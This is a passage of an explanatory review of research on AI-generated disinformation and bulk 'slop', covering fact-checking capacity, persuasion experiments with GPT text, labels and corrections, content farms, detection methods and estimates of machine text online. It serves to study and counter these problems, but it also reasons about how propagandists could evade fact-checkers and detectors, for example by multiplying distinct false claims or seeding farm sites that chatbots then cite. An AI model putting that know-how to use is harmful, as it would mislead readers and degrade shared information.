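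Full Fact published over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 14 a week. Its software monitors millions of sentences a day (Full Fact, 2025). Software can find far more suspicious claims than people have time to investigate, and some campaigns send their fakes directly to fact-checkers to use up that time.

This workload depends more on the number of different claims than on the number of posts. If 400 posts all repeat the bay-leaf claim, one good fact-check can answer all of them, however well edited they are. If a model instead invents 400 unrelated falsehoods, an organisation that publishes 14 pieces a week would need more than six months to answer them. A propagandist with limited time might therefore escape more checks by adding new claims than by polishing old ones, provided the new claims attract readers.

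A verdict also has to reach the people who see the falsehood. In Britain and other countries outside the United States, Meta directed users from rated posts to the relevant fact-checks, according to an April 2025 article by Full Fact. A reworded post could appear without a link to the fact-check if the platform failed to recognise that it repeated a claim fact-checkers had rated.

Meta has ended this programme in the United States and replaced it with community notes, in which users propose context to appear under a post. A note appears only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, so many proposed notes never appear. The new system still depends partly on professional fact-checkers. Full Fact reports that about a third of the notes on X, which has a similar system, use fact-checks as a primary source.

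### What a direct test would involve

The experiments above test only indirectly whether editing helps a falsehood pass a fact-check, because none gave fact-checkers raw and edited versions of the same false article. In a direct test, editors could take machine-written articles containing false claims, correct the style and remove contradictions and invented sources, without changing each article's main claim. Researchers would then give each professional fact-checker one version of each article, mix in true articles and allow normal access to the web and to earlier fact-checks. They would record which articles each fact-checker chose to investigate, how long each investigation took and the verdict.

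Such a study would take a lot of fact-checking. Suppose fact-checkers reach the right verdict on 90% of the raw articles and 80% of the edited ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 200 verdicts on each version. The total of 400 is more than half the number of pieces Full Fact published in 2025.

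## Whether selection and editing make false text more believable

Researchers use two measures of how well a false article convinces readers. *Credibility* is how far readers trust the article, and *persuasion* is how far their opinions move after reading it. A reader may believe a news story about migrants without changing their view of immigration. Most experiments compare machine text with human text. The few that bear on selection or editing used GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose raw output was often poor.

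### The best GPT-2 stories

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports three experiments run in 2019 with three sizes of GPT-2. Brundage worked at OpenAI, which gave the team early access to the model.

In the first experiment, researchers gave each model the opening one or two sentences of a *New York Times* article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and had it write the rest. They then picked each model's most convincing stories, rejecting those with bad grammar, factual errors or sudden changes of subject. About 500 people per model each read one story and rated it on a four-point scale from "not at all credible" to "very credible". Readers found the chosen stories from the two larger models about as credible as the real article.

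That result is imprecise because, with roughly 100 readers per story, two equally credible stories could easily differ by ten percentage points by chance. Every machine story also opened with genuine *Times* sentences, which may have made it somewhat more credible.

Selection could do less for the smallest model, because a curator can't pick a good story if the model hasn't written one. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives examples of errors the researchers screened out, including a congressman who chairs a committee that doesn't exist and an explanation of "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors still appear in the stories they showed to readers. In another story from the same model, an ambassador refers to "legitimate game-show celebrations".

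In the third experiment, the researchers did not curate the stories. They generated 300 per model and used a short program to delete advertising lines, newsletter offers and unfinished last sentences. They then showed 200 randomly chosen stories per model to about 200 people, so each story had roughly one reader. On an index from 1 to 10, average credibility was 6.65 for the smallest model, 6.72 for the middle one and 6.93 for the largest, according to a summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025).

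The difference between the two results doesn't measure the effect of curation, because the two experiments used different scales and different readers. The third experiment also had no *New York Times* article for comparison. Readers might have given the real article 6.9 as well, or 8.5. To measure what curation adds, the researchers would have had to show selected and unselected stories to the same group of people and ask the same question about both.

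### Real propaganda against GPT-3

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues came much closer to such a test in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had traced to Iran or Russia, and wrote down each article's main claim in plain English. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Several of the claims were false or debatable.

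GPT-3 then wrote three articles on each topic. Its prompt contained one or two sentences from the original that stated its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. The researchers discarded outputs that were too short or too long but did not otherwise screen them for quality.

In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and gave an opinion on the claims about the other four without reading about them. The table shows how many people agreed or strongly agreed with the claims.

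| What people had read | Agreed | Gain over no article |
|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | – |
| GPT-3 output, all 18 articles | 43.5% | 19.1 points |
| GPT-3 output, after curation | 45.6% | 21.2 points |
| GPT-3 output from edited prompts | 46.4% | 22.0 points |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 points |
| Edited prompts, best of three outputs per topic | 52.7% | 28.3 points |

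Generated text that nobody had selected for quality had more than four-fifths of the effect of the original propaganda. Human help added two or three points in the middle rows of the table and nine in the last row.

To curate the articles, someone read all 18 and removed the two that didn't make the intended claim in either the title or the text. For that to raise the average from 43.5% to 45.6%, the two discarded articles must have scored about 19 points lower than the others on the same topics. That gap is as large as the average effect of a GPT-3 article, so the two probably persuaded hardly anyone, which is unsurprising because the survey asked about a claim they never made. The curator caught GPT-3's failures to follow the prompt but didn't make any article more convincing.

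Goldstein and colleagues edited the prompts by correcting the language of the example articles and replacing the excerpt from the original propaganda with their own statement of the claim. The output may have become more persuasive because the examples were better written. But the prompt now also contained almost exactly the sentence that the survey would ask about, so the output may simply have made that point more directly. Because their measure might favour GPT-3, the researchers also asked readers about trustworthiness and writing quality. GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda on both, though only 38.7% of readers had found the originals trustworthy.

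The experiment tested curation and better prompts, but nobody edited the output itself, so it can't show the effect of a person revising a finished article line by line.

### Picking winners after the race

The 52.7% in the last row may be too high, because Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey answers to pick the best of the three articles on each topic and to measure how persuasive those articles were. An article can come first partly because it happened to reach readers who were already inclined to agree.

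If the survey divided its readers evenly, about 400 people read each article, and a result near 46% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The highest of three equally persuasive articles would then score about 2 points too high on average, and this error would be smaller if the articles really differ. The error can therefore account for at most about 2 of the 6.3 points between the last row and the 46.4% for all outputs from edited prompts.

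A greater difficulty for a propagandist is that the choice relied on the answers of hundreds of readers. An operation normally has to choose before publication. If the persuasiveness of different drafts follows a normal distribution, the average gain from choosing one of three is about

gain = 0.85 × *r* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of persuasiveness between drafts, and *r* is the correlation between the curator's judgment and readers' reactions. The survey results suggest a σ of about 7 points. A curator with an *r* of 0.5 would gain about 3 points, and one with an *r* of 0 would gain nothing. With 20 drafts, the constant rises from 0.85 to 1.87.

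An operation could also pay a small group to choose the most persuasive text. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* to prepare a misleading article about economics. ChatGPT wrote 20 statements, 59 people rated how persuasive they were, and the top seven went into the article. Different people later read the article, so ratings that were high by chance couldn't inflate the final result. But the researchers didn't test a version with unselected statements, so the experiment doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

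### Models whose raw output is already fluent

Newer models produce fewer drafts that a curator needs to discard. Williams and colleagues describe a test of 24 models by Hackenburg and others, in which larger models were only marginally more persuasive than smaller ones. The advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. Kreps and Goldstein's teams had to screen for those qualities. If every draft makes the intended claim, the two-point gain from removing drafts that don't will disappear.

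Picking the best of several good drafts could still help, provided the drafts differ. If σ fell from 7 points to 2, a curator with an *r* of 0.5 would gain less than one point by choosing among three drafts.

There is some evidence that model output remains uneven. Williams and colleagues had 13 models write material for an invented British election operation: social-media profiles, posts, replies and the first two sentences of news articles. One story accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds, and another gave a false date for local elections. Across three experiments, 2,340 participants each saw unedited items from one model mixed with human-written ones and labelled each item "human" or "AI".

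Text from nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time. Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 62%. About a fifth of its items fooled at least three-quarters of the people who judged them, but for every model, at least 12% of items fooled fewer than half. A curator who could tell these groups apart could raise the success rate by choosing the more convincing items.

Selection can make machine text more believable with little work. Some of the "posts" from two older models, Llama 2 and Gemma, were refusals to write the post, which participants easily recognised as machine text. Without these, the two models would have been among the most human-like of all. Anyone who read the output before publishing it would delete the refusals, but an unattended program might post them.

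These figures measure whether people took a text for human writing, not whether they believed it.

### False text by people and by machines

Several experiments have compared how credible readers find false text written by people and by machines. Many found little difference, even when no one had edited the machine text.

In *Beliefs and Sharing Intentions of Human- and AI-Generated Fake News* (2026), Stefkovics and Gere showed people in 27 European countries eight headlines about Russia's war in Ukraine. Half were real and half fake, and GPT-4 had written half of each from a simple prompt. Participants were less likely to believe and share the fake headlines, but it made minimal difference whether a machine or a person had written them. The pattern was much the same in every country. In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025), readers trusted fake articles on climate, gender and vaccines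 equally whether a model or a person had written them, except that they trusted the model's anti-vaccine articles more.

Results for social-media posts and news written by older models are mixed. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Spitale and others in which people recognised false tweets slightly less well when GPT-3 had written them than when humans had (scores of 0.89 and 0.92). They also cite a study by Bashardoust and others in which readers found machine-written fake news less accurate than human-written fake news. In a survey about a propaganda site with ties to Russia, the site's articles were as persuasive after it adopted AI tools as before.

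If raw output already does as well as human propaganda, an operation has less reason to pay an editor. But a skilled editor might still produce something better than either, because much human propaganda is badly written. The originals that Goldstein's team collected, for example, contain typing errors.

Guidance in the prompt may make false text more believable, reducing the need for editing. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model wrote 2,000 false claims, some with guidance on the strategies of misinformation. With more guidance, average believability rose from 2.68 to 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even then, the claims scored 0.19 points below matched claims that fact-checkers had examined. All the raters were personas simulated by a model, so this is weak evidence about people.

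### Rewriting for persuasion

Crowd workers in Chen and Shu's experiment caught fewer political falsehoods after ChatGPT had rewritten them to be more convincing. The few hand-revised stories in the Penn State competition also fooled readers more often than the rest. Both results suggest that rewriting can make a falsehood more believable, but neither study compared an unedited machine-generated article with an edited version of the same article.

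A Norwegian project called NxtGenFake studied what models change when asked to persuade. In *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models*, Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues (2025) collected 19 propaganda articles from before ChatGPT's release. They chose articles that made a largely true central claim but left out important details or took things out of context. Five models, including ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, then wrote new versions in a "more persuasive, compelling and stronger tone than the original".

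On average, every model used more persuasion techniques than the human writers did. The main increase was in emotionally loaded language, almost all of it negative, such as "laughable fragility". Appeals to authority and fear also became more common, while rarer techniques such as name-calling disappeared, so the rewritten articles resembled one another more than the originals did. These are preliminary counts by a single annotator. Alvestad and colleagues left open whether readers find the new versions more persuasive.

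The models added loaded language more than anything else, but readers may not respond to it. Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible* describes a later test from the same project, in which Americans compared machine-written and human-written disinformation without knowing the source. They rated the machine text as more credible and informative, and more of them wanted to read on, but it did not score highly on emotional appeal. Jære gives no sample size or scores.

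The project found that machine propaganda tends to cite authorities vaguely, with phrases such as "according to researchers", which give a fact-checker nobody to contact. An editor who named a professor instead might persuade more readers but would also give the fact-checker a lead, so making a false article more believable can also make it easier to check.

### Labels and disclaimers

Kreps and colleagues tested a warning in their second experiment. They gave the largest GPT-2 model the first sentence of three news stories about a migrant caravan, from the left-leaning *HuffPost*, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. Two people ranked 20 outputs for quality, and the researchers used the top-ranked one. Each of 1,506 participants read an original story, a machine-written version, or a machine-written version below a disclaimer. The disclaimer began "This article might contain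 false or misleading information" and mentioned doctored images and AI-generated content.

The disclaimer's effect depended on readers' politics. As Spearing and colleagues summarise it, the disclaimer made Democrats trust a story less if it suited their views but made no significant difference if it didn't. For Republicans it was the other way round. People who read online news every day were more likely to lose trust in a story after seeing the disclaimer. No group read a genuine story with the disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have reduced trust in true news as much.

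Neither the stories nor the disclaimer did much to change opinions on immigration or the border wall. Goldstein's survey found large effects, but its questions were very different. Most Americans already had a view on immigration in 2019, whereas probably few had a firm opinion on whether Saudi Arabia was paying for the wall. People are less resistant to false claims about unfamiliar subjects, regardless of how well the claims are edited.

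Labeling a message as AI-generated seems to have even less effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for four little-known policies, such as paying college athletes, and edited the messages by hand only to correct factual errors. They told each of 1,601 Americans that an AI model had written the message, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but support in this group rose about as much as in the others. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2 points.

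Older people did react less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. The messages were accurate and argued from evidence. A label might weaken a personal story more, if readers value the story because somebody lived it. For evidence-based arguments like the ones in these messages, though, a publisher who avoids the EU's labelling duty by claiming human review would gain little persuasive power by omitting the label.

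### Warnings and corrections

Spearing and colleagues compared several countermeasures in two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. The misleading articles argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich and for companies benefit everyone. The researchers combined and lightly edited ChatGPT's output to imitate what a malicious user might do. In the second experiment, the article included invented experts and statistics.

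Some participants read a passage beforehand about how AI systems pick up biases and fabricate evidence, a kind of advance warning that psychologists call *inoculation*. Others read a correction afterwards, with a list of criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found the arguments misleading. A third group saw only ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

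Everyone then rated how much they agreed with various statements, including one that tax cuts for companies and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The table gives the average difference in agreement, in standard deviations, between people who had read a misleading article and people who had not. The figures are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Condition | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
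|---|---|---|
| Article under a human name | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Article under ChatGPT's name | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| ChatGPT's name, with the standard line | 0.58 | not tested |
| ChatGPT's name, with inoculation | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ChatGPT's name, with correction | not tested | 0.48 |
| ChatGPT's name, with inoculation and correction | not tested | 0.20 |

Neither the name on the article nor the standard line made a significant difference in either experiment. Inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general, but it did not significantly reduce the influence of the article they then read. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers were more suspicious but didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws.

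The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, but much of it remained. Only the warning and correction together brought readers back to a level statistically indistinguishable from that of people who had never seen the article. The correction was 77 words long and didn't address each argument. More detailed corrections generally work better, so a fuller one might have done more on its own.

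The correction may not have worked better than inoculation, since the difference was well within the range of chance. The outcome is also partly a matter of opinion. Someone can support tax cuts for honest reasons, so agreeing with that policy is a less clear sign of having been misled than agreeing that bay leaf tea cures measles.

A correction of this kind addresses the article's claim, so it should still work when the prose has been polished. The experiment can't confirm this, because everyone who read a misleading article read an edited one. Participants who received a correction also read it right after the article, whereas many people who read a false story online never see its correction.

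## Unedited text in bulk and its effect on online information

The experiments on belief used text meant to convince readers. Most bulk machine text is instead published to earn money from page visits, even if the visitor believes none of it and leaves after ten seconds. Its publishers have little reason to pay for editing, so they release the text without checking it for errors.

The common name for such text is *slop*. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the word in May 2024 by comparing it to spam, according to *AI Slop*, an essay on the term's definitions. He applied it to material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Machine-written text that somebody requested or checked isn't slop in this sense. Merriam-Webster, which made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, defines it by low quality and large quantity.

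### How bulk text earns money

A content farm is a website that publishes many cheap articles to attract visitors. Automated exchanges place advertisements on its pages, often without the advertiser knowing which site it is paying. In October 2025, a farm called "News 24" falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed. Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that the story carried advertisements for companies including Expedia and AT&T.

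*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) used a detector to find websites whose prose is mostly machine-written, then compared about 10,000 of them with 13,851 other sites. In its broad sample of the web, 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial motive, against 60% of the others. The machine-written sites more often used AdSense, Google's advertising service for sites of all sizes, and less often asked for subscriptions or donations (3.1% against 8.6%). A site that earns its money from single visits from search engines has already been paid by the time a reader notices a bad article, so it loses less than a site that depends on returning readers.

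The largest group with a common owner had 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site covered one narrow keyword, like "eggs", and together they held more than 290,000 posts. At ten minutes a post, one person would need about 27 years of full-time work to check them all.

Another group of 32 sites had no advertisements. Its articles linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links to website owners who want to rank higher in search results. Hardly anyone has to read these articles, since only a search engine's software has to find the links. Many other sites belonged to ordinary businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, that had used a model to fill their pages.

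Social media platforms also pay creators for popular posts. ADM+S Centre's *Behind "AI slop"* (2026) describes research on producers in China, who could typically make more than 50 videos a week. Some reported earning 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month. Columbia SIPA's *"AI Slop" and the Information Ecosystem* reports that established producers recruit and train newcomers to target American audiences, because advertisers pay more to reach them.

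### Errors that nobody intended

A publisher who doesn't care what readers believe can still mislead them. The clearest evidence comes from newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,507 online articles and then checked 200 of them by hand. Of the 100 that the detector had labelled fully machine-generated, 41 contained at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, compared with 5 of the 100 labelled human-written. AI use may not account for the whole difference, because small local papers used AI more than large ones and may also have fewer people to check articles of any kind.

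An unintended error can become propaganda when someone else finds it useful. A content farm called CitizenWatchReport published a false story that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated it, and large social media accounts in the United States then spread it, NewsGuard reports.

It is less certain that the web as a whole has become less accurate. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a model extract up to five checkable claims from each web page in a sample, and paid 50 people to look them up. Months with more machine text did not have a higher share of refuted claims (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27). But each person checked claims from only five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages from 33 months, or fewer than eight a month, and could easily have missed a real increase. The model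 also skipped vague statements, which are common in machine text and hard to refute.

### How bulk text gets caught

The easiest sign to recognise is a remark the chatbot left behind. For NewsGuard's first count, in April 2023, analysts searched the web for phrases that chatbots often produce and used software to classify the text they found, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. They identified 49 sites, and MediaPost's *AI-generated news sites more than double* put the total at 125 a few weeks later. He and Govindan found a site whose car-maintenance guides all began with the marker that chatbots put before a block of code. DC Weekly, a website in a Russian campaign, was identifiable because it published parts of its prompts.

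Such remarks rarely cause false alarms. But they are easy to delete, so a count based on them depends as much on how careless people are as on how much text is machine-generated.

Posting rates are harder to disguise, because a farm needs volume to make money. One of the 18 sites had 26,316 posts, all under the name of a single invented author. At ten posts a day, a person would need seven years to write that many. Research by He and Govindan also covered older sites that were publishing before ChatGPT. Those that had become mostly machine-written gained new pages at 2.3 times their earlier rate, while other sites slowed to 0.7 times theirs.

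Software can also look for near-duplicates by cutting each page into chunks, calculating a short number from each and searching for the same numbers on other pages. This catches copied articles and templates, but a model that writes every page afresh leaves few exact matches. Comparing meaning instead of wording helps only a little. Dolezal and colleagues found that machine-written pages resembled one another 33% more than other pages did, but the average similarity was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical.

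Sites with a common owner often share infrastructure, such as an advertising account or an unusual combination of software. Among sites with an AdSense account, 17.3% of the machine-written ones shared it with another site, compared with 8.8% of the rest. A shared account is by itself weak evidence that a site is machine-written, since honest publishers also own several sites.

Spam filters get round the weakness of single clues by combining them. In a simple filter, each clue multiplies the odds that a site is spam:

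new odds = old odds × (how common the clue is among spam sites ÷ how common it is among other sites)

Suppose one new site in ten is a machine-written content farm, which gives odds of 1 to 9. A shared advertising account is about twice as common among these farms as among other sites, so finding one raises the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. Suppose also that posting dozens of articles a day under one name is 30 times as common among farms, and that a leftover chatbot remark is 50 times as common. Adding the posting rate raises the probability to 87%, and adding the remark raises it to 99.7%. If an editor deletes the remark, the probability is still 87%. The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, which is rarely quite true, but it shows why editing the words protects a bulk publisher less than someone who posts a single article.

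Google's spam policies also prohibit "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or machines write them. The policies prohibit buying an expired web address to exploit its old reputation as well. He and Govindan found signs of this practice in Bing's results. Of 1,669 machine-written sites whose addresses predated 2023, a third had addresses that had earlier been unused or inactive. One of these addresses had belonged to a nonprofit for the study of government and later hosted articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

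### LinkedIn's button

On 30 July 2026, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on each post. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how users' reports help the company adjust the software that ranks posts. LinkedIn also blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comments a day and has replaced its tool for rewriting users' posts with one that only proofreads them.

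More than a million people used LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button in its first two weeks, according to Rogelberg (2026). LinkedIn reported that posts it classed as slop were getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier. The company both classified the posts and counted the views, so the figure doesn't show how much slop its software missed. Users' reports don't reliably identify machine text either, because ordinary readers recognise it little better than chance, and some may press the button because a post is dull or because they disagree with it. This would matter a good deal if LinkedIn used the reports as evidence of who wrote the posts, but less if its aim is to show fewer posts that people dislike.

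### How much of the web is machine-written

Published estimates of the AI-generated share of web text range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they count different things. Several draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that copies billions of web pages about once a month. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 of its snapshots. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026) took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. Dolezal and colleagues sampled newly published English pages from the Internet Archive. The marketing firm Graphite classified 65,000 articles from Common Crawl, according to Axios (*The web is still mostly written by humans, study finds*).

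| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages online, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages online, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages online, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
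| Axios, on Graphite | New articles, to May 2025 | About half |
| He and Govindan | Sites first archived in January–July 2026 | 21% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |

The figures for pages online are lower than those for new pages partly because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center, which published the study by Bestvater and colleagues, explains that only 10–15% of pages in each snapshot carried a date. The figure for dated pages is therefore limited, since those pages may differ from the rest.

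The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both studies used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what the archive had captured. But even if none of the excluded pages contained machine text, 33% of the remainder would still be about 19% of the total. Another part of the gap probably comes from correcting for the detector's errors. The simplest form of such a correction is

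true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, with a false-positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, the true share of machine-generated pages is (20 − 2)/(80 − 2), or about 23%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated false-positive rates from snapshots taken before 2022, when the web contained hardly any machine-generated text, and detection rates from texts of known origin. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of flagged pages without correcting it.

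The correction is accurate only if the assumed detection rate is. Suppose people had edited much of the machine text in the example, so that the detector caught only 50% of it. The true share would be 18/48, or 38%, but researchers who still assumed 80% would report 23%. Counts made with detectors therefore tend to miss machine text that people have edited. They also include human text that a model has polished, and they don't measure whether any of the text is true.

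Detectors can also miss text from new models. When He and Govindan judged each site from 15 pages, they missed 1.5% of machine-written sites, compared with 15% when they used one page, and their false-positive rate was 0.12%. But in September 2026 they made 67 new sites with the updated version of a commercial website builder, and their method recognised none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so their 21% figure is a minimum. The commercial version of Pangram correctly classified all 1,320 pages in another test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free detector.

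Despite these problems, the studies all show that the share is rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before.

### NewsGuard's list and the newspaper audit

By March 2026, NewsGuard had identified 3,006 AI content farms in 16 languages. A commercial detector now finds candidate sites, and analysts remove false positives. To count as a content farm, a site must consist substantially of machine text, show strong evidence that nobody supervises it properly, look like the work of human writers and fail to disclose its use of AI, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues.

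The list includes only the sites NewsGuard has found, so it can't show what share of news sites are farms. NewsGuard reported that the total had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. If the total had only just doubled, it would have grown by an average of about 125 a month, so the recent pace may reflect a better search tool as well as more farms. NewsGuard also sells the list to advertisers, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. On the other hand, the criterion about supervision excludes any farm that edits its articles well.

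The newspaper audit covers publishers with editors. Russell and colleagues collected articles from 1,528 papers between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% of the articles fully generated and 3.9% a mix of human and machine writing. The combined rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Among topics, weather had the highest rate. Among articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, the rate was 31%, perhaps because bilingual papers use models to translate.

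Readers would seldom know that an article was machine-generated, since only seven of 200 flagged articles sampled from different newspapers disclosed the use of AI. The audit relied mainly on a detector made by Pangram, whose chief executive, Max Spero, is one of the researchers. Results from GPTZero, a competing product, matched Pangram's on 88% of 1,000 test articles, but on only 78% of those that Pangram had labelled machine-generated. Pangram's detector can also miss machine-written text. One article it labelled human-written contained a machine-written quotation, which the reporter had probably received from the person quoted.

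### What people actually see

A published page may go unread. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. Pages on the least connected 99% of domains accounted for 79% of the growth in machine text. In August 2026, the machine share was 27.5% in the least connected group and 11.6% in the most connected one, which includes large platforms and institutions such as the Internet Archive and Harvard.

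Search results also favour human text. In Graphite's study, machines wrote about half of new articles, but people had written 86% of the articles that Google Search returned. Counting published articles alone would therefore greatly overstate how much machine-written text someone using Google is likely to see.

Social media feeds may contain more machine-written text. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X are flooded with AI spam* describes how Pangram asked users of its browser extension to share results for about a million posts they had scrolled past on five platforms. According to figures quoted in *As social networks fill up with AI slop*, the detector classed 13.8% of all items as machine-written and 25.7% of those over 250 words as fully machine-written. The rate for long LinkedIn posts was 41%. People who install an AI detector and agree to share their data are not typical users, and they may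 not have read the posts they scrolled past. Even so, these data measure exposure more closely than a count of published pages does.

### Search results

Machine-written sites reach people who search for advice. In 2025, He and Govindan searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to guides. At least one mostly machine-written site appeared in the first ten results for 44% of the searches, and in the first twenty for 64%. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites.

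One machine-written guide among ten search results may do little harm if the others are good. The study measured how often searchers encounter these guides but didn't check their accuracy, so it can't show how often searchers get bad advice. It also used how-to questions, which content farms can easily answer in bulk. Searches for breaking news or a particular company might give different results.

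### Chatbots that cite machine text

A chatbot with web search repeats what it finds, often in one confidently worded paragraph. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran a detector on the pages the chatbots cited. The detector flagged about 16% of the pages as machine-generated, with the highest share for questions about the environment. Graphite found a similar share, 18%, among chatbot citations.

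These numbers again concern the origin of the cited pages, some of which may be accurate. But chatbots are particularly vulnerable to poor sources because, according to research that Allaham and Diakopoulos cite, reputable news sites block AI companies' software more often than misinformation sites do. When few good sources cover a subject, a farm's article may be among the few pages a chatbot can read.

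Propagandists can exploit this gap. In 2024, NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about 19 false stories from a Russian network of 167 websites that used AI to write its content. The chatbots debunked the stories 245 times and refused to reply 144 times, but in other answers they repeated the claims and treated sites such as the invented "Boston Times" as local newspapers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. The 2024 proportions are out of date, but anyone can still use the method, and the articles don't have to convince human readers.

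### Later models trained on machine text

Developers train language models largely on text from the web, so machine text published today can become training data for future models. Researchers worry about *model collapse*, in which each generation of models is trained on the output of the last and loses some of the variety in human writing.

Models trained on generated text lose rare material first. Suppose that 1% of human texts mention an unusual fact, and a model reproduces this proportion exactly. If the next model learns only from 100 of its outputs, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the 100th power) that none of them mentions the fact, so the next model can't learn it. Real training sets are much larger and usually keep older human texts, so the next model could still learn the fact.

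Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages were more alike in meaning in months with more machine-generated text (a correlation of 0.47), which is one sign of reduced variety. They note that it is still unclear whether models collapse when they learn from the output of many different systems, as they would on the open web. Neither this group nor Visokay and colleagues trained a model on the web pages they measured, so the harm to future models remains a prediction.

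Developers can filter their training data, but common quality filters check for repetition, missing punctuation and other signs of badly extracted text, so fluent machine-generated text passes easily. Filtering out pages identified as machine-generated would remove more of it, but would also remove accurate pages and still miss much of the generated text that people had edited.

### Institutions that relied on effort

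Many institutions used to receive a limited number of submissions because each one took time to write. In *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan collects 50 examples of what happens when that limit disappears, including in job applications, public comments on regulations, insurance claims and peer review, and grades the evidence for each.

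Some of the strongest evidence comes from cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) analysed 5 million of them from Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs. Using an AI tool raised an applicant's chance of a reply by about half, but the link between a letter's fit to the job and its chance of a reply weakened by 51%. A tailored letter used to show that the applicant was interested enough to spend time on it. Once anyone could produce one in seconds, employers looked more at previous work.

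By April 2025, AI had generated 51% of spam email, according to a Columbia University study. Email providers already had filters that judge senders and links as well as wording, so their defenses did not depend on spam taking effort to write. Digg, a website relaunched for users to share and rank links, was less prepared. It found automated accounts posting within hours of the relaunch and closed its app in March 2026, Rogelberg reports.

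The collection lists only problems, so it can't show how often institutions cope. Narayanan points out that some of its sources are companies that sell a remedy. But the examples suggest that bulk text can do harm even when every submission is true. A regulator with 50,000 accurate comments to read may miss one from a person the rule would seriously harm.

### Trust in accurate text

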